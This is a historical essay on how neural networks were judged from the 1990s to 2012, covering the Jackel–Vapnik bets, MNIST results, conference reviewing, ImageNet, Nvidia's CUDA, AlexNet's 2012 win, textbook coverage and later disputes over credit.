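Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets about this puzzle on 14 March 1995, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as a witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 somebody other than Vapnik would find clear conditions and bounds explaining why big neural networks working on large databases were "not so bad". Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

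Jackel and Vapnik each lost the bet he had proposed. Jackel owed a dinner in 2000. Vapnik lost because of a cheque reader from his own laboratory, which processed an estimated 10% to 20% of all cheques written in the United States in the early 2000s, according to slides by LeCun.

The wording of the first bet shows that both agreed that big networks did well on large databases. They argued only over whether anyone would explain it. They were colleagues comparing the same evidence. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared methods for reading handwritten digits, lists both among its eleven authors and appeared in the year of the bets. Vapnik later accepted that deep learning performed impressively. He still had reservations in 2015, when he suggested that it had the flavour of brute force, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come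 from the Devil?* (2015).

Neither bet covered the possibility that the main limits were practical, as Hinton later argued.

### What the test results showed

A researcher around 2003 did not have to rely on theory, because both camps tested their methods on the same handwritten digits, a collection called MNIST. The best systems enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits. Some used simple shifts, rotations and skews. Simard and colleagues added elastic distortions that imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. Their comparison included these results:

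| Method | Distorted copies | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Simple | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | Simple | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine ("virtual SVM") | Simple | 0.6% |
| New convolutional network | Simple | 0.6% |
| Two-layer network | Elastic | 0.7% |
| New convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

A neural network set the record, but neural networks and support vector machines had the same error rate, 0.6%, when both used the same kind of distortion. The comparison did not include a support vector machine trained on elastically distorted copies of the data. A neutral reader would have concluded that neural networks were competitive, but would have seen no clear sign that they were about to pull far ahead.

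Schmidhuber's 2014 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, notes that a group of neural networks also won a 2003 NIPS contest on selecting useful features, but that support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in those years. *Deep Nets* (2018), written from the perspective of computer vision, calls the overall performance of the networks of the 1980s and 1990s disappointing, with a few exceptions.

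The gap between the methods was wider on harder images. In his 2007 talk, LeCun reported tests on stereo photographs of small objects. Against plain backgrounds, the best support vector machine had an error rate of 11.6%, compared with 5.8% for a convolutional network. When the objects were off-centre and surrounded by clutter, the rates were 43.3% and 7.8%. Replacing the network's last layer with a support vector machine cut the error further, to 5.9%, so the support vector machine's weakness came from working on raw pixels, not from how it drew boundaries.

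LeCun was comparing his own method with a rival's, and many vision researchers would have given the support vector machine hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. Still, the difference was very large, and it appeared five years before the ImageNet result.

LeCun argued that support vector machines can approximate any function, but that some functions require an impractically large machine if it has few layers. In his example, computing the parity of 400 pixels takes 2³⁹⁹ terms in a standard two-layer logical formula but only 399 XOR units in a tree. He accused machine-learning researchers of alternating between "defeatism and denial" about such problems.

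### Peer review after 2000

By 2000, neural networks had become unwelcome even at NIPS, which had begun as a neural-network conference. In the introduction to their 2003 paper, Simard and colleagues wrote that the NIPS organisers had pointed out in 2000 that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. "Support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" were positively correlated with it.

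The remark is good evidence of a pattern, since it dates from the period and the organisers could see the submissions. It does not establish the cause. Simard and his co-authors gave no figures, and the reviewers may have been biased against the term or may have been reading weaker papers. Each of these could also have reinforced the other. A laboratory head quoted by Deep Dojo recalls having to press students to work on neural networks around 2000, because they feared rejection. If able students avoided the subject, the remaining papers would have been worse on average.

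Reviewers had reason to be suspicious of neural networks, which had a reputation for needing what Simard and his co-authors called "arcane black magic". A reader could not easily tell whether a good result came from the method or from months of adjustment. In a 2021 interview reproduced in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024), Peter Norvig of Google remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of "sample number 347" in a set of digits. His interviewer recalled the Stanford computer scientist Daphne Koller saying, in about 2003, that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig agreed about the over-tuning, but looking back, he thought the networks' better results should have been a sign that the approach was good.

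Neural networks' reputation for being hard to get working was partly out of date. The 2003 network used a simple recipe. Its designers had tried most of the customary tricks and left them out because they did not help. In his 2007 talk, LeCun responded to the complaint that only he could make convolutional networks work. He pointed to Mike O'Neill, who had published a working digit reader on a website for programmers.

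In the same talk, LeCun mentioned a "deep learning satellite session" that he, Hinton, Bengio and their allies held alongside NIPS that year but outside its official programme. Satellite meetings can have ordinary causes, though people often cite this one as a sign of exclusion. The conference was not closed to the argument, since LeCun gave the talk, in which he diagnosed the NIPS community with "an acute convexivitis epidemic", at one of its workshops. He also reminded his audience that the machine-learning conference ICML had given its 2006 best-paper award to work that made support vector machines faster by giving up convexity.

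Neural network researchers found computer vision harder to enter. In early 2012 LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the field's main conference, to withdraw a paper on labelling every pixel of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. An anonymised copy of the letter soon circulated online. LeCun said the system beat all published results on three standard data sets and ran about ten times as fast as its competitors. It learned all its features from the pixels, and he was astonished that the reviewers had counted this against it. He called them clueless or biased, and said he was giving up on vision conferences until more of their reviewers took an interest in learned features.

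ICML accepted the work a few months later. Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012) reported in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* that it labelled a 320-by-240-pixel picture in less than a second. The acceptance suggests that the CVPR reviewers had undervalued the paper, and shows that such work could be published at a leading machine-learning conference before the ImageNet contest that autumn.

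The CVPR reviewers never explained their reasons publicly, so the only account comes from the researcher they had angered. They may have had a defensible reason. Many vision researchers wanted to understand how images convey information about a scene, and hand-designed features made that understanding explicit. They might learn little about street scenes from a network that learned everything from pixels, even if it labeled the streets correctly.

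Authors in every branch of machine learning made similar complaints about reviewing. When ICML (2012) surveyed participants after its 2012 conference, one rejected author conceded that the reviewers had "raised valid points", another blamed inexperienced reviewers for very variable quality, and a third respondent said that really novel papers were almost always rejected. The hunch.net post *Decision by Vetocracy* protests at the treatment of the Offset Tree, a fast learning method unrelated to deep networks, with a tight mathematical analysis. NeurIPS, as NIPS is now called, rejected one of LeCun's papers in 2021, even though he was by then successful. He said that this had happened to him a number of times over the years, according to Analytics India Magazine.

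Reviewing is partly random, so any single rejection is weak evidence of prejudice. The correlation that the NIPS organisers noticed in 2000 is stronger evidence, because carelessness alone would not explain a link to one term in the titles.

LeCun continued to see the demand for guarantees as the main cause. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy in a prize lecture at NIPS, because so much of it lacked a theory. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations". The evidence was ample for digits and cheques, but it hardly existed for ordinary photographs before 2012, so a researcher in 2003 could doubt that neural networks would transform computer vision without ignoring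 a known result.

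## The data, the processors and the early signs from 2006 to 2012

Before 2012 there was little evidence that deep networks worked well on ordinary photographs, because getting it took more labelled pictures and computing power than neural-network researchers had. Fei-Fei Li's group supplied the pictures and Nvidia the processors, though neither was planning for neural networks. Meanwhile, deep networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising digits, speech and traffic signs, so an attentive observer had some warning.

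### ImageNet

As a graduate student at Caltech, Li built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI, this taught her that vision programs tend to do better with larger and more varied training sets. Li hypothesised that a program, like a child, must see many examples of a thing before it can recognise one at a glance, according to *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025). The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted a collection on that scale. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. Her office neighbour at Princeton, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, had spent twenty years helping to build it.

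In their slides *Where have we been?* (2017), Li and her former student Jia Deng present the project as an answer to overfitting, the same worry that had counted against large neural networks. Most researchers tried to avoid overfitting by improving the model, but Li proposed collecting far more data. The slides date from five years after the project's great success, so they may make her reasoning look tidier than it was in 2007.

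Others besides her mentor had doubts about ImageNet. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on it as a student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people saw little intellectual interest in collecting data. Deng has recalled critics asking why anyone would try to recognize thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognize one kind well. The first two ImageNet contests gave the critics some support, since the programs of the time gained little from the data.

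Li first planned to hire undergraduates to check pictures found through web searches. Her slides with Deng give the calculation that ended this plan:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds

One person working without a break would have needed 19 years to label the pictures. The group then considered letting programs choose the pictures, but such a collection could only be as good as the best programs of the day. A student told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures, and the budget allowed three people to look at each one.

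The finished ImageNet collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The main existing contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010.

Li's group announced ImageNet before it was complete. The abstract of *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes helping programs "index, retrieve, organize and interact with images", and does not mention neural networks. The CVPR conference organisers gave the paper a poster instead of a talk. Li's group started an annual contest in 2010 to attract more interest, using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories.

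### Graphics processors

In November 2006 NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips to do other calculations, and said it could solve complex problems up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches. Computer Graphics World's *Nvidia Introduces CUDA Architecture for Computing on GPUs* (2006) mentions product design and data analysis as possible uses. Jensen Huang also hoped for customers in weather simulation and oil exploration. Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) says the first buyers would be "hardcore gamers", who would pay $449 or $599 for a card.

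Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, according to *The Chosen Chip*, Witt's (2023) New Yorker profile of the company, as quoted by Understanding AI. This is weak evidence that investors doubted CUDA, because the financial crisis also happened that year. CUDA's download figures are better evidence of low interest. Witt reports that downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. During those years, neural-network researchers were getting some of their best results with CUDA.

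A graphics chip contains hundreds of small processors that work at the same time. In a game, each can draw a different part of the screen. The design suits any job made up of many similar, independent calculations, which describes most of neural-network training. Each unit in a layer adds up inputs from the layer below, and its total doesn't depend on the other units in its own layer, so 500 processors can work out 500 units at once. A convolutional network is even easier to divide up because it repeats the same small calculation at every position in a picture. The program can also process several pictures at once and add up their corrections at the end. Only the layers have to be processed in order, upwards to produce an answer and downwards for backpropagation.

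### Successes before October 2012

Several groups reported results that an outsider could have read before the ImageNet contest of 2012. The error rates are the share of images or words that each system got wrong:

| Year | Task | Earlier or rival method | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Handwritten digits, without using the layout of the pixels | 1.4% | 1.25% |
| 2010 | Handwritten digits, any method | 0.4% | 0.35% |
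| 2011 | Traffic signs | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 2011 | Telephone conversations (Microsoft) | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| 2012 | Spoken searches and commands (Google) | 16.0% | 12.3% |

In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used pre-training to prepare a network with three hidden layers. On the 10,000 test digits, it made 15 fewer mistakes than the best support vector machine tested under the same conditions. This was not a record, since a convolutional network that did use the layout of the pixels had reached an error rate of 0.4% in 2003. The result mattered because it showed a way to train several fully connected layers. Other neural-network groups and DARPA took up the method, but most vision researchers did not. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher, later wrote in Communications of the ACM that methods for learning without labels had achieved little on the tests his colleagues cared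 about.

In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a graphics chip could train deep networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. For a network with 100 million parameters, this reduced several weeks of training to about a day. The next year Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group in Lugano used graphics chips to train a large, fully connected network on distorted copies of handwritten digits. They used backpropagation alone, without pre-training or convolutional layers, and set a record error rate of 0.35%. The improvement was tiny, but the experiment was important because it suggested that backpropagation, the method of 1986, had mainly lacked computing power and examples.

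The speech results were harder to dismiss because well-tuned commercial speech recognition systems already existed. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's chips and presented the results at a conference. Hinton told Witt that he then emailed Nvidia to say he had "just told a thousand machine-learning researchers" to buy its cards and to ask for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

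Hinton also began a summer project at Microsoft that year. Within months, he and two graduate students matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that the approach removed about a third of speech recognition errors on telephone conversations. One of Hinton's students took the approach to Google. By the summer of 2012, some of the largest technology companies knew that deep networks could beat a mature system on a practical task, though a vision researcher could still have regarded speech as a different problem.

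The Lugano group's work on traffic signs came closer to computer vision. Its convolutional networks won a 2011 contest to recognise 43 kinds of sign, with an error rate of 0.6%, against 1.2% for the average human tested. LeCun's group came second among the machines, also with a convolutional network, and the best method without a neural network made more than six times as many errors as the winner. The Lugano group also won a contest on handwritten Chinese characters that year.

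Traffic signs and written characters have standard shapes, though, and vary far less than dogs or kitchen tools. The contest organisers had also already cut each sign out of its photograph. Malik recalls that vision researchers regarded the usual collections of digits and tiny photographs as "toy datasets", and that he was one of the sceptics. He told Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world collections it used. The Toronto group noticed the work in Lugano and cited two of the Swiss papers in its 2012 paper.

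### The contest of 2012

Contestants had about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their programs could make five guesses about each test photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), the organisers' slides for the workshop that followed, lists 107 registrations and 30 submissions across the contest's three tasks. Six teams entered the main task.

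The official results page, ImageNet (2012), includes each team's description of its method. Five of the six teams relied on hand-designed features, such as summaries of the directions of edges in small patches of the picture. The Oxford team called its system "conventional". The sixth team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton from Toronto, trained a convolutional network directly on the pixels. The network had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures from the full ImageNet collection. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%.

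*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, with a new prologue. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. LeCun's 1998 digit reader had a similar design, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters to its 60,000. AlexNet's training set was only about twenty times larger, so it had around 50 parameters for each training picture, compared with one in LeCun's network. Anyone who judged the risk of overfitting by counting parameters would have expected AlexNet to fail.

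The network overfit at first, and Krizhevsky and his co-authors used two main remedies. They trained it on random 224-by-224-pixel pieces of each 256-by-256 picture and on their mirror images. This gave them 2,048 times as many training pictures, though many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, a recent technique from Hinton's group that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training picture, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. To speed up training, they used rectified linear units. A smaller test network learned six times faster with these than with S-shaped units.

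Depth mattered as well as size. Each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters, but removing any one made the results worse.

AlexNet needed graphics chips because training it took so much arithmetic. The network had 630 million connections, and training went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Producing the answers took roughly 70 million billion multiplications, and backpropagation added about twice that number. A processor doing a billion multiplications per second, one after another, would have needed more than six years, while two gaming cards took five or six days. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of the units on each and let the halves exchange signals only at certain layers.

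Rival teams had the same 1.2 million pictures and could also use graphics chips, as an Amsterdam team had done to train a support vector machine for the 2011 contest. AlexNet made much better use of the pictures and the chips. Its 16.4% error rate came from averaging five networks, which helps most methods, but a single network with an error rate of 18.2% would still have won easily.

The main entry did not use pre-training. In their contest slides, Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the network as "entirely supervised", meaning that it learned only from labelled pictures. They expected learning from unlabelled pictures to help, but left it out to keep the experiments simple. Anyone who had predicted the revival of deep networks because of the 2006 papers would therefore have been partly wrong about the reason.

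### The trend before AlexNet

The earlier contests gave no hint of such a jump:

| Entry | Team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | University of Tokyo | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 winner | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |

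The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year. Without the Toronto team, it would have risen slightly in 2012. The organisers changed some of the categories each year, so small differences mean little, but progress with hand-designed features seems to have nearly stopped. Li has written that after two contests she wondered whether she had lost her bet.

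A straight line through the first two results would have reached 16.4% in about 2015. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the previous rate. Each percentage point is usually harder to remove when the error rate is already low, and on a scale that allows for this, the jump equalled four to six years of progress. AI Impacts also notes that two earlier years are too few to show the trend's shape. The jump was large, but someone in 2011 could reasonably have expected 16% by the late 2010s.

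Earlier results could not have predicted the winner, because nobody had entered a deep neural network in the competition before. The useful evidence came from other fields, where deep networks kept improving as researchers gave them more computation and more examples. To expect the same with photographs, a forecaster had to judge that they were not fundamentally different from speech or traffic signs. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors extended the pattern further and said that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets", though they did not yet know how far the pattern would hold.

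### How vision researchers reacted

Krizhevsky presented the results at a workshop in Florence in October 2012, after the talks by the Oxford and Tokyo teams. LeCun, who had withdrawn his paper from CVPR in anger earlier that year, stood up afterwards and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". The organisers were more restrained in their slides, where they listed convolutional networks as the latest of three promising techniques, one from each contest, and asked whether to hold another contest in 2013.

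Malik, who was also there, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how general the result was. Some doubted that the network could also find and outline the objects in a scene, or that other laboratories could get the same performance. People also raised the old worry about poor local minima. These were sensible questions after one success by one team, and sceptics and supporters went back to their laboratories to test them. Malik says the evidence was clear within a year or two. Ross Girshick and colleagues, for example, adapted the Toronto design to locate objects and got the best results yet on PASCAL VOC.

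The contest changed even faster. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winner's error rate was 11.7%. Many of the teams were newcomers, which explains part of the shift, but established groups switched too. The Oxford team's conventional system had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an Oxford entry that used a single convolutional network "similar to" Krizhevsky's, which had an error rate of 17.7%, and gives the team's best result as 15.2%.

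Hand-designed features lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program must find every object in a picture. The Amsterdam team won that task in 2013 with hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. By 2014 almost every team in the contest was building on convolutional networks.

Within months of the Florence workshop, and without waiting for the follow-up studies, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had founded in order to sell it. Li and Deng's 2017 slides list better object recognition among the outcomes they had expected from ImageNet, and put the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes".

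## What textbooks, anniversaries and histories recorded

When AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the standard AI textbook covered neural networks in about ten of its roughly 1,050 pages. Its first edition, in 1995, had given them a whole chapter. Textbooks, anniversary conferences, histories and awards record what researchers think their field has achieved. Those from before 2012 are good evidence of how neural networks looked to people who did not know that deep learning would succeed. After the 1980s, few of the researchers who produced these records ruled out neural networks. They usually treated the networks as one respectable method among many.

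### Textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three earned doctorates under Minsky. Students elsewhere therefore learned what AI was from people trained at two universities, one of which, MIT, was home to the best-known critics of neural networks.

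Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the most widely adopted of these books, published in 1977. He specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the subjects now most closely associated with neural networks, but he never mentioned neural networks in the book. Haigh's teachers assigned him an updated edition about fifteen years later. Nils Nilsson had worked on SRI's Minos machine in the 1960s, but his 1980 textbook, the first serious competitor to Winston's, covered only symbolic AI.

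Elaine Rich, a recent graduate of Carnegie Mellon, dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. She wrote that many people had tried to build learning programs that started from a random network, that "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that she would not discuss the approach further. This was too strong, since Widrow's single-layer rule was already used in antennas and Ivakhnenko had described an eight-layer network by 1971. But it was close to what Widrow himself later told Olazaran about American attempts to train several layers. The backpropagation paper appeared three years after Rich's book. The book went through several editions and became the main rival to Winston's.

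These books reached a fast-growing audience. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, recommended an AI elective in its 1978 model curriculum, covering mainly knowledge representation, search and system architecture. By 1991 it recommended nine lecture hours on AI and robotics for every computer science student.

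### The standard textbook from 1995 to 2020

The 1980s revival of neural networks took several years to reach ordinary courses. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that Manchester students who started a year after him learned about neural networks in the main second-year AI courses. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named connectionism as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and artificial life, a broad label that covered simulated evolution and insect-like robots.

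Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and it quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. Its treatment of neural networks changed with each edition:

| Edition | Where neural networks appear |
|---|---|
| 1995 | One of 27 chapters |
| 2003 | Material tied together with statistical and symbolic learning |
| 2009 | One section of about 10 pages |
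| 2020 | Two of 29 chapters, about 64 pages |

Russell and Norvig added sections on newer learning methods, including support vector machines, to the 2003 edition of their textbook, according to the bookseller Powell's. For the third edition, published in 2009, they completely rewrote the introductory chapter on machine learning to stress "a wider variety of more modern learning algorithms". One section of that chapter covered neural networks. The preface's list of major changes since 2003 includes more on planning, Web search and learning from very large data sets, but it omits neural networks, though Hinton's group had published its method for training deep networks in 2006. The cover shows Charles Rosen, who led the Minos project, because his team later built Shakey, a symbolic robot.

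Russell and Norvig gave other learning methods little space too. Support vector machines, then far more fashionable than neural networks, got only about four pages, and decision trees, which classify examples by asking a series of questions, got about eleven. Russell and Norvig cared most about reasoning under uncertainty, to which they gave five chapters and more than 200 pages. A student in 2009 would have come away thinking neural networks were a useful technique with no special promise.

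The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has one chapter on deep learning and another on deep learning for language. Its contributors include Ian Goodfellow and Jacob Devlin, who both made their names in deep learning. Support vector machines no longer have their own section. The publisher, Pearson, dates the book to April 2020, more than seven years after AlexNet. Logic, knowledge representation and planning still fill almost three times as many pages as the two deep learning chapters.

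David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, changed in a similar way. In the first edition (2010), *Neural Networks* was a subsection of the chapter on supervised learning. In the second edition (2017), it became a full section, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, which kept the old opening and added that the networks had had "considerable success in low-level reasoning" where training data were abundant. The third edition's history section, *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes neural networks as the state of the art for images, video and speech.

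Some authors put neural networks near the front of their textbooks long before the rise of deep learning. Nilsson left them out of his 1980 book but made *Neural Networks* the third chapter of his 1998 textbook.

### The Dartmouth anniversary of 2006

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a three-day conference to mark fifty years since the summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name. The project's funding proposal had listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest, and its organisers had invited Minsky because of his early work on them.

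James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who directed the anniversary, reported on it for AI Magazine in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006). He mentions "the ongoing debate of how useful neural networks might be in achieving AI" and writes that Simon Osindero, working with Hinton, "discussed more powerful networks". He then turns to two talks on what brain research might offer, and says nothing more about neural networks' prospects at the time. That same summer, Hinton, Osindero and Teh published the paper on training deep networks that revived the subject.

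The brevity alone means little, because Moor had to cover more than three dozen talks and events in a few pages. The programme from Dartmouth College (2006) is a better guide to what the organisers thought. They scheduled an hour-long session of two talks, called "The Future of Network Models", on the first afternoon. Hinton and Osindero's talk was "From Pandemonium to Graphical Models and Back Again". Pandemonium was a 1950s design by Oliver Selfridge, who also spoke at the conference, in which layers of simple detectors passed their results upwards. The organisers had clearly not forgotten neural networks, but this was one of more than a dozen sessions.

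The disagreements Moor singled out as the main ones are better evidence of what seemed important. One was whether AI should rest on logic or on probability. John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", still favoured logic, while Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". Another was whether AI should imitate human psychology or use whatever methods succeeded. Norvig reported that statistical methods could translate between Arabic and English reasonably well, though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

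Charniak and Norvig were right that learning from large amounts of data was beating hand-written knowledge, and they credited this to statistics and search. Half of the case for deep learning was therefore already familiar at Dartmouth, though Moor did not connect it with the talk on networks. Deep networks later took over both language processing and translation.

Minsky told the audience that he had dropped neural networks before 1956 because he thought other approaches using computers could make more progress. He also complained that too many AI researchers did what was popular and published only their successes. A neural-network researcher whose paper had lost out to work on support vector machines might have made the same complaint. Nilsson said there were many routes to the summit, and Moor agreed that it was good to explore many of them, since nobody knew which was best.

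### Nilsson's history

In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) came closer than these other authors to identifying what would succeed. He finished the book in 2009, after fifty years in the field, so it is both an insider's memoir and a record of what seemed promising at the time.

Nilsson remembered Charles Rosen in his office with yellow pads, working by hand through one scheme after another for training several layers of a neural network. None worked. Nilsson said of backpropagation, "Why didn't we think of that?"

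Neural networks are one of seven main topics in Nilsson's chapter on machine learning. He described NETtalk and ALVINN, a network built at Carnegie Mellon that steered a van using video images of 30 by 32 pixels. ALVINN's designers later replaced it with a system called RALPH, which used specially written image-processing routines. In 1995 RALPH steered a car for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. On this evidence, neural networks looked like an early experiment that better engineering had overtaken. His section on neural networks does not mention the Bell Labs cheque reader, which would have given the opposite impression.

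Nilsson ended the chapter by asking which learning method was best. He wrote that most people in the field agreed that having a lot of data mattered more than the choice of method, so researchers should spend their time gathering it. Li's group presented ImageNet the year he finished the book. AlexNet needed that data, but the systems it beat had it too, so the choice of method mattered more than Nilsson's colleagues supposed.

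Nilsson was bolder in his chapter on language and vision, where he called hierarchical models one of the "potentially most promising developments" in computer vision and perhaps in all of AI. These models build up in stages from pixels to whole objects, and he noted that the newer ones learned each stage from massive data sets rather than having it designed by hand. AlexNet broadly fit this description three years later.

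Nilsson gave the deep network of Hinton, Osindero and Teh as one example, but he spent longer on a design by Jeff Hawkins, the creator of the Palm Pilot, and Dileep George, a Stanford student. He considered the feedback connections in many of the new systems an important advance. These ran from higher levels to lower ones, so that a guess about the whole picture could sharpen the perception of a part. When AlexNet classified a picture, signals travelled only from lower levels to higher ones. Nilsson had picked the right family of methods, but he was wrong about one of the features he expected to matter, and he gave no date. Still, his book shows that an AI researcher outside the neural-network camp could see the potential of learned layers in 2009.

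### Other names, conferences and departments

Nilsson warned readers that he took "a rather generous view of what constitutes AI", which included some engineering and statistics. An author with a narrower definition could honestly survey AI and leave out most neural-network research.

Much of that research had never belonged to AI departments. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern-recognition researchers had formed a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools. Manchester's neural-network specialists had trained in electrical engineering and physics. Once "artificial intelligence" meant symbolic AI, most computer science departments had no obvious place for connectionists. Haigh says they continued their work under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

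The same thing happened to other successful work. In the 1970s ARPA counted speech recognition as AI, but IBM did not see Jelinek's statistical speech group as AI. The term "artificial intelligence" was also losing its appeal. By 2010, it appeared in Google's collection of English-language texts less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s.

Researchers also met separately. Two general conferences had dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen, and NIPS grew much larger than the main American AI conference. Michael Wooldridge, the British computer scientist who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few agreed to join. Committee members judge which papers a conference accepts, so the specialists' absence made it harder for other AI researchers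 to learn about work in machine learning.

Wooldridge's story suggests that by then machine-learning researchers had at least partly chosen the separation. Haigh attributes their reluctance to the stigma attached to the AI label and to the dominance of symbolic AI in the older societies. But the story comes from Wooldridge's 2021 book and concerns a single conference. Different labels also can't explain the rejections at NIPS around 2000, because reviewers there knew what neural networks were.

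### Prizes before and after 2012

ACM was slow to give the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to neural network researchers, but for years it rarely gave it to other AI researchers either. AI researchers won the award several times in its first ten years, and in 1994 Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared it for work on expert systems and speech recognition. None of the next sixteen awards went to anyone in AI.

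The 2011 Turing Award ended a gap in awards for AI. It went to Judea Pearl for Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to observations by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Russell wrote that within a few years of Pearl's work, leading researchers from both the logical and "neural-network camps" had adopted a probabilistic approach, often called simply "modern". On this view, neural-network researchers had largely joined a broader movement. AlexNet followed in 2012, from one of the researchers most committed to neural networks.

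Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, chiefly for Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine, which suited a physics prize because they borrow their mathematics from physics. AlexNet relied on neither, so anyone who learned the history from the Nobel Prize alone would be misled about which methods won in 2012.

### Disputes over credit

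These prizes strengthened a popular story in which a few people kept believing in neural networks while everyone else laughed at them. Much of it is true, since Hinton's group was small and had many critics. But Schmidhuber did not share the Turing Award, although his group in Lugano had also developed new kinds of networks before 2012.

Schmidhuber has objected for years that the prize-winners get credit for methods that others published first. In 2020 he criticised the decision to give Hinton the Honda Prize, a Japanese technology award. Besides making the claims for Linnainmaa and Ivakhnenko, he says in his 2022 history that Amari published a Hopfield-type learning network in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. These claims are about dated publications, so others can check them.

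How much credit an early publication deserves is harder to judge. Linnainmaa published backpropagation first, but Rumelhart's group showed other researchers what networks could learn with it. Prizes for the first publication and for the demonstration could reasonably go to different people. Schmidhuber's complaint is strongest where later authors used an idea without naming its source, and weaker where he treats the first appearance of an equation as the decisive step.

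Some replies addressed Schmidhuber's position rather than his evidence. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog's *The Missing Interdiscipline* quotes two from a mailing list for neural-network researchers in 2022. One participant called Schmidhuber "part of history, not a historian". Sejnowski suggested leaving the matter to be "sorted out by historians one hundred years from now". Schmidhuber has a stake in the outcome, but so does Sejnowski, who helped invent the Boltzmann machine and published his own history of deep learning in 2018.

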